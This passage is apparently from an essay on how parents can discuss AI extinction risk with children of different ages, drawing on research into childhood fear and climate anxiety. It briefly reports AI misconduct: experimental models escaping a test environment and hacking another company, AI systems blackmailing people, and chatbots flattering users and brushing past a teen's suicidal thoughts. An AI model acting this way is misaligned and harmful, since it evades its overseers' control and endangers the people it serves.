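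If this is even roughly right, very few families can have discussed extinction. At most 39% of these young people hear about AI from their parents more than rarely, and most of what they hear is about schoolwork. Families in California were similarly silent about nuclear war in 1983. Levenstrong wrote in August, before Coxon resigned, so conversations at home may have changed since.

He thinks parents stay silent because they feel unqualified. He cites figures from Barna, a research firm that studies religion and family life. A third of parents are seriously concerned about privacy and a quarter worry that AI could weaken their child's ability to think, but only 17% are actively trying to learn about the technology. Parents who feel unqualified to talk about AI and homework will probably find it harder to talk about extinction.

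None of these figures measures what young people fear. Someone could repeat Goldenring and Doctor's survey of worries in a few weeks, with AI extinction on the list, and parents would learn more from it than from another poll of adults.

### Whether children will hear it anyway

The publicity has given parents a new argument for raising the subject. If a child is going to hear that AI may kill everyone, it seems better to hear it from someone who loves them. The argument depends on how likely the child is to hear it elsewhere, which varies a great deal with age.

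Teenagers are likely to come across warnings about AI catastrophe online. Coxon's post was viewed 110 million times, though by fewer people than that, and most of them were probably adults. But campaigners had been trying to reach a wider audience well before September. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were sponsoring social media posts and working with influencers, including the YouTube star Hank Green. An eight-week fellowship for experienced creators required 60% of their output to deal with AI's effects on society, which could mean lost jobs as well as catastrophe. One of the fellows came from BookTok, the part of TikTok where people talk about novels, so a teenager looking for something to read can now come across these warnings too.

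So a parent's silence now has little influence over whether a fifteen-year-old hears the claim. It mostly means they hear it from someone else, probably in a crude form. The phrase "could exterminate humanity within the decade", from the summary of Brown's story, leaves out a lot that a parent could add. If Hubinger's estimate is only a little above 10%, he thinks there is nearly a 90% chance that AI won't kill everyone in the next ten years. The warnings are also about future systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search. A teenager who uses it for French homework may conclude that the warnings are silly, or become frightened of the app on their phone.

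A parent could explain that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, found that current systems couldn't make humanity lose control of AI. For that to happen, AI would have to get much better at planning far ahead on its own, hiding what it is doing and resisting attempts to shut it down. Even a parent with a high p(doom) can say this honestly, but they shouldn't promise that it will stay true. OpenAI has disclosed that experimental models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, with no human involved.

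The publicity also makes it easier to wait until a child asks, as Mowshowitz preferred, because children who have seen the headlines know enough to ask. But they may not ask a parent. According to Levenstrong, a third of teenagers have discussed something serious with an AI instead of a person. When Steinberg asked Google's chatbot Gemini how AI would kill everyone, it listed four kinds of catastrophe within a couple of seconds, including one in which an AI "neutralizes" humans who get in its way. Steinberg used the answer in a funny column, but a twelve-year-old reading it alone at night might be frightened.

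Chatbots' tendency to agree with users is another reason not to leave the conversation to them. Levenstrong describes a Stanford test of eleven leading models on personal dilemmas, in which the models sided with the user 49% more often than human respondents did. The test did not include questions about extinction, but the same tendency would make a chatbot a poor companion for a child who has decided that everyone is going to die.

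The argument that children will find out anyway mostly fails for small children. A five-year-old doesn't read X or follow anyone on BookTok. She might hear something from an older brother, in the playground or through the kitchen door, but she might equally hear nothing for years. A parent who tells her now ensures that she hears about it at an age when she can understand very little of the explanation. Being ready to answer her questions is a much smaller step than raising the subject.

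The hardest cases are children of about eight to eleven, who may or may not have heard about existential risk from AI. A parent can find out first by asking what people at school say about AI. If the child mentions only a classmate who used it to write a book report, a talk about the risk can probably wait.

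## What to say at different ages, and how far climate advice carries over

A parent who asks what people at school say about AI may hear that it is going to kill everyone, and advice on how to answer is hard to find. Children's Mercy's *AI understanding for kids*, a guide from an American children's hospital, suggests telling younger children that AI is like a very smart parrot, which repeats words without understanding them. For teenagers, it compares AI to GPS, because they still have to decide what to do. These comparisons help a child who trusts a chatbot too much, but they are a poor reply to a child who has heard about extinction, because AI can do harmful things that a parrot can't, such as hacking a company, as OpenAI's experimental models did.

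Many parents haven't talked to their children even about using AI safely. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) cites a Common Sense Media report in which about 47% of children aged 9 to 12 said that a parent or guardian had never talked to them about it.

There is far more advice on climate change than on AI, and it comes from psychologists, psychiatrists and paediatricians. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to be honest, hopeful and "action oriented", and to suit what they say to the child's age. In ParentMap's *My Daughter Is Scared of the Future. So Am I* (2026), a psychologist gives such advice to a parent who, like their 12-year-old, worries about both climate change and AI. The psychologist treats the two fears alike, which is reasonable for some of the advice but not all of it.

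### The conversation, step by step

The professionals' advice is similar enough to combine into a single conversation, which starts with the parent's own feelings. ecoAmerica's *Supporting Children's Well-being and Building Resilience as Our Climate Changes* (2025) stresses that children's well-being depends closely on that of the adults looking after them. Child Mind Institute's *Kids and Climate Anxiety* advises parents who feel overwhelmed to stop and come back to the conversation when they are calmer. Parents can admit that they worry too, and say that a walk or some deep breaths help.

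Next, the parent finds out what the child has heard and is picturing. The source could be a headline, a film or a classmate's joke, and each calls for a different answer. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risks, gives similar advice for conversations in general. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends listening first, avoiding jargon and admitting that experts disagree.

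The parent then answers the question truthfully and briefly. The American Psychiatric Association's *5 Key Things to Know About Kids and Climate Change* recommends talking realistically, without playing up doom or minimising the danger. The ParentMap psychologist suggests saying both that this is a scary thing to think about and that the child can handle it. The combination comes from SPACE, a treatment for childhood anxiety that works through the parents. In a clinical trial, SPACE did as well as individual cognitive behavioural therapy, but the trial tested a whole course of treatment rather than a single statement like this one.

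After that, the parent can mention the people working on the problem. Jennifer Louie, a psychologist at the Child Mind Institute, often reminds children that many smart people are working on climate change and that it isn't the child's problem alone. The parent can also suggest something the child can do. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Climate Change and Climate Distress in Youth* (2024) particularly recommends acting in a group with other young people.

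Finally, the family goes back to ordinary life. The ParentMap psychologist suggests about twenty minutes of real conversation, followed by going for a walk, composting or writing to a member of Congress. In the psychologist's experience, a silly game also works, though there is "no data to support this one".

### How a parent's words affect fear

Nobody appears to have tested a whole conversation with children about AI existential risk, but researchers have tested whether words alone can frighten a child, as the psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed in 1977. Andy Field and colleagues told children good or bad things about unfamiliar animals, then asked how afraid they were of the animals. Children in these early experiments, however, might simply have given the answers they thought the adults wanted.

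*Fear information and the development of fears during childhood* (Field and Lawson, 2003) therefore added two measures that are harder to fake: whether children avoided the animal, and a task designed to detect attitudes that people don't deliberately report. Bad information made children more fearful on all three measures, and good information made them less so.

In *The effects of verbal information and approach-avoidance training on children's fear-related responses*, Lester, Lisk and colleagues (2015) reused Field and Lawson's stories and avoidance test with 160 children aged 7 to 11. Children in the story groups heard a threatening story about one Australian marsupial and a pleasant story about another. The researchers then invited each child to reach into two covered boxes and stroke the animals supposedly sleeping inside. The boxes actually held furry toys and straw. The threatening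 story increased fear and avoidance, and the pleasant one reduced them. Training children to push pictures of an animal away with a joystick had much less effect.

In *The verbal threat information pathway to fear in children*, Field, Lawson and Banerjee found that children aged 6 to 8 and 12 to 13 kept their new attitudes to the animals for up to six months.

Parents' words have a large effect on children's fear too. *The Role of Parental Verbal Threat Information in Children's Fear Acquisition* (Nimphy, Mitrou and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 samples of children whose parents had said threatening things about something new. In the ten experiments, these children were on average 1.26 standard deviations more afraid than the comparison children (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.75), so the average child who heard the threat was more afraid than about 90% of those who didn't. Across all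 the samples, the effect did not clearly depend on the child's age. Most of the studies relied on children's own reports of fear, and the effect on behaviour is less certain.

Four of the studies in the review concerned swine flu or Covid-19, which are more like AI than an unknown marsupial is. In all four, children whose parents said more threatening things were more afraid, though in one this held only for the younger children. None was an experiment, so some parents may have been answering questions from children who were already frightened.

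All this supports keeping the answer short and leaving out vivid detail. It also makes accuracy more important, because children who know nothing about a subject tend to believe what an adult tells them. In the experiments, the researchers corrected the false stories afterwards, but a parent who overstates or dismisses the danger from AI may never correct what they said.

Good information can also reduce a fear that a child already has. Simple Science's *Knowledge Beats Fear* (2011) describes a study in which researchers made children afraid of the cuscus, another unfamiliar animal, and then tried to undo the fear. Giving the children plenty of positive information worked best. A child who has picked up a crude version of the AI warnings may likewise feel better after hearing more. But a cuscus is harmless, and parents who believe the AI warnings have less positive information to offer.

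### Why the conversation should end

The ParentMap psychologist describes a mother whose 12-year-old son was upset by a school lesson about warming oceans. They spent an hour talking and reading about it, growing sadder as they went. The mother thought it was one of their best conversations ever, but the next three months were their worst. Both were prone to anxiety, and the talks became a habit. This is co-rumination, in which two people repeatedly go over a worry together without reaching a conclusion.

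In *Adjustment trade-offs of co-rumination in mother–adolescent relationships*, Waller and Rose (2010) surveyed 516 American pupils, aged about 10 to 17, and 200 of their mothers. They asked the pupils how they talked with their mothers, how the relationship was and how anxious or depressed they felt. Pupils who co-ruminated more with their mothers had better relationships with them, but also more enmeshed ones, meaning that the boundary between the two people's lives was weaker. These pupils were also more anxious and depressed.

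The closeness seemed to come partly from ordinary confiding, while the enmeshment was linked only to co-rumination. So parents can probably end a conversation and still be close to their child. Co-rumination was most strongly linked to enmeshment, anxiety and depression when it was about the mother's problems. If a parent thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, a conversation about the child's question can easily turn into one about the parent's fear. If the child starts comforting the parent, the parent should end the conversation.

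These findings, like most of the climate research, are correlations, and anxious teenagers have more worries to go over. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, a 2026 paper about friends, also describes large differences between teenagers, some of whom benefit from such talk. Twenty minutes is therefore a rule of thumb, and a fifteen-year-old who is still learning something new after an hour doesn't need to stop.

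### Where AI differs from climate change

The advice about listening, being brief and stopping doesn't depend on what the threat is, but other parts of climate advice rely on facts about the climate.

First, climate advice can rely on agreement among experts. The Australian Psychological Society's *Talking with children about the environment* calls climate change one of the "most certain" long-term issues facing children, so a parent can explain it much as a science teacher would. A parent who tells a child that AI may kill everyone is passing on one side of a dispute, and should say so. That parent can also truthfully reassure the child that many experts think AI won't cause human extinction, a comfort that parents discussing climate change don't have.

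Berman, a social worker at the Child Mind Institute, suggests making climate action a core family value that guides decisions about holidays and cars. That suits a slow problem like climate change, which the child will still be working on at forty. A parent who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe within five years can't honestly tell a nine-year-old that there will be plenty of time to help after university. But the parent shouldn't volunteer a date either. A nine-year-old who hears that the world may end in five years will have a date to count down to, and if nothing happens by then, the child will find it harder to believe the parent about other things.

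Children can see climate change in floods, smoke and hot classrooms. AACAP and the Child Mind Institute recommend a family emergency plan, which gives the child something definite to rely on. There is no equivalent plan for human extinction. The Center for AI Safety suggests pointing to real incidents, such as AI systems blackmailing people, to make the danger concrete. That might help a sceptical seventeen-year-old but would only give a frightened nine-year-old something else to picture.

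The Australian Psychological Society's *How to talk to children about climate change* tells worried parents that their children are probably worried too. Children are much less likely to share their parents' worry about AI, especially small children, who may have noticed nothing.

The largest difference between climate change and AI existential risk is the prospect of extinction. Climate harm comes in degrees, so each tonne of carbon avoided makes the future slightly better, and parents can prepare children to live in a hotter world, whereas they can't prepare them to live after human extinction. The American Psychiatric Association's advice not to play up "imminent planetary doom" is easy to follow when doom exaggerates the science, but harder with AI existential risk, because doom is the risk parents are explaining. The closest AI equivalent to a slightly cooler planet is a slightly lower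 chance of disaster, which a teenager can understand but a small child probably can't.

Children can also do much less about AI risk than about climate change. Composting and cycling reduce emissions a little, but a ten-year-old who stops using a chatbot for homework does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Teenagers can study the subject, start a school discussion group or write to a politician. Younger children are better off with an activity that has nothing to do with AI than with a pretend task that makes them feel responsible. The ParentMap psychologist's view that action needn't be proportionate to the problem still applies. However, in Ojala's study, the children who put more effort into the climate problem were slightly more anxious or low.

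### When hope is honest

Grounds for hope are central to meaning-focused coping, and parents with a high p(doom) may feel that they have none to offer. "Lots of clever people are working on it" is true whatever the parent's estimate, but a child will usually hear it as "so they will fix it". A parent who puts the risk at 10% can mostly leave that impression uncorrected. At 50%, the parent should add that nobody knows yet whether those people will succeed. A useful test is whether the child would feel tricked if they later found out what the parent really thought.

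The parent also has to believe in the reason for hope. The Center for AI Safety mentions government testing of AI models and calls for international treaties. A parent who thinks the tests are useless shouldn't offer them as comfort, and one who agrees with Mowshowitz that most people who join AI companies hoping to help end up making things worse should be careful about praising the companies' safety teams.

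Even so, a p(doom) of 50% leaves a 50% chance that no such disaster happens. The parent can also sincerely say that they may be wrong, since people who know far more have reached much lower figures. At 90%, these reasons for hope are weaker but still real. Parents can also truthfully offer hope that doesn't depend on the forecast, such as "I'm glad you told me" and "we'll look after each other", which may be most of what a young child wants to know.

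### "Will AI kill us all?" at 5, 9 and 15

The table gives example answers for a child who asks this at each of three ages, once the parent has found out where the question came from. The parent's estimate is of the chance that AI kills everyone within the child's lifetime. Nobody has tested these answers on children, and parents should change the wording to sound like themselves.

| Age | A parent who puts the risk at 10% | A parent who puts the risk at 50% |
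|---|---|---|
| 5 | "I don't think so, and nothing like that is happening now. Some grown-ups worry that AI could get too strong one day, so people are working to keep it safe. That's a job for grown-ups, not for you." | "Nothing like that is happening now. Some grown-ups worry that AI could get too strong one day, and so do I. People are working to keep it safe. That's a job for grown-ups, not for you." |
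| 9 | "Probably not, but it's a fair question. Some people who build AI think it could get so clever that nobody could control it. Other experts think that's very unlikely. I worry about it a bit, but I think we'll probably be all right." | "I don't know, and nobody else does either. I'm more worried about it than most people are. Plenty of experts think I'm wrong, and I hope they're right. I'll look after you as well as I can." |
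| 15 | "I'd guess one chance in ten in your lifetime, so I think it probably won't. Some experts say far less, and a few say it's nearly certain. Read people on both sides and tell me what you think." | "I think it's about as likely as not. That's higher than Geoffrey Hinton's number, and he knows far more than I do, so I may well be wrong. I still want you to plan for a long life, because there's a good chance you'll have one." |

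For a five-year-old, the two answers are nearly the same. The parent at 50% only has to drop "I don't think so" and admit to some worry. The child may be asking whether a robot is coming tonight, and either parent can say no to that. If the child then asks whether it will happen one day, the parent at 50% can say "I don't know. I hope not." The child doesn't need a longer explanation. For climate change, the American Academy of Pediatrics suggests starting children under five with birds' nests and the seasons, and leaving disasters for later.

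Nine is probably the hardest age for a parent who thinks the risk is high. The child is old enough to notice an evasion, like the eight-year-old whose father replied that people who are alive can't be extinct. A parent who puts the risk at 50% would be lying if they said "probably not", and "I don't know" is much less comforting. The child may then ask, "Will it happen before I grow up?" A parent with short timelines has to say that it could, then stay with the child for a while before they do something else together. The parent can leave out percentages unless the child asks for one.

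The ParentMap psychologist says that children become able to think through hypothetical futures at around twelve, and that some of them can't stop. A fifteen-year-old can therefore follow an argument about probability but can also lie awake over it. Teenagers who want to know the parent's estimate of the risk should hear it, along with how uncertain it is and who disagrees. The answer for a parent who puts the risk at 50% ends with the possibility of a long life, because homework still matters. It's fine if the teenager concludes that the parent is wrong, and the parent shouldn't keep arguing until the teenager is just as frightened.

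### When a worried child needs professional help

AACAP makes the point that distress about climate change is not an illness, because the threat is real, and the same should apply to a child who worries after reading what AI researchers say about extinction. The sign of a problem is how much the worry disrupts the child's life. The Child Mind Institute advises parents to consider professional help when intense anxiety gets in the way of school, friendships, family life, sleeping or eating on more days than not for at least two weeks. A teenager who watches videos about AI risk every day might be fine, but probably isn't if they skip school or stay up all night to watch them.

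AACAP's other warning signs include panic attacks, extreme fear of being apart from parents, fatigue and obsessive thinking. The Child Mind Institute describes a girl so worried about the climate that she insisted her family avoid long car trips and food in plastic packaging. An AI equivalent might be a child who panics whenever anyone in the house uses a voice assistant. Giving in to every such rule tends to strengthen the anxiety, so the institute recommends compromise, and professional help if the child often gets very upset when someone breaks a rule.

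Children with severe climate worries often have other major worries, and some have an undiagnosed anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment is much the same as for other anxiety, usually cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches children how their thoughts and behaviour affect their feelings. A therapist treating a child's worries about AI doesn't have to agree with the parent about how likely a catastrophe is, or persuade the child that AI is safe.

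A child who talks about wanting to die, or says there is no point in living, needs help the same day. Parents should also ask whether the child has been confiding in a chatbot. A psychologist writing for ParentMap read conversations in which a teenager mentioned suicidal thoughts and the chatbot briefly acknowledged them before going back to casual chat.
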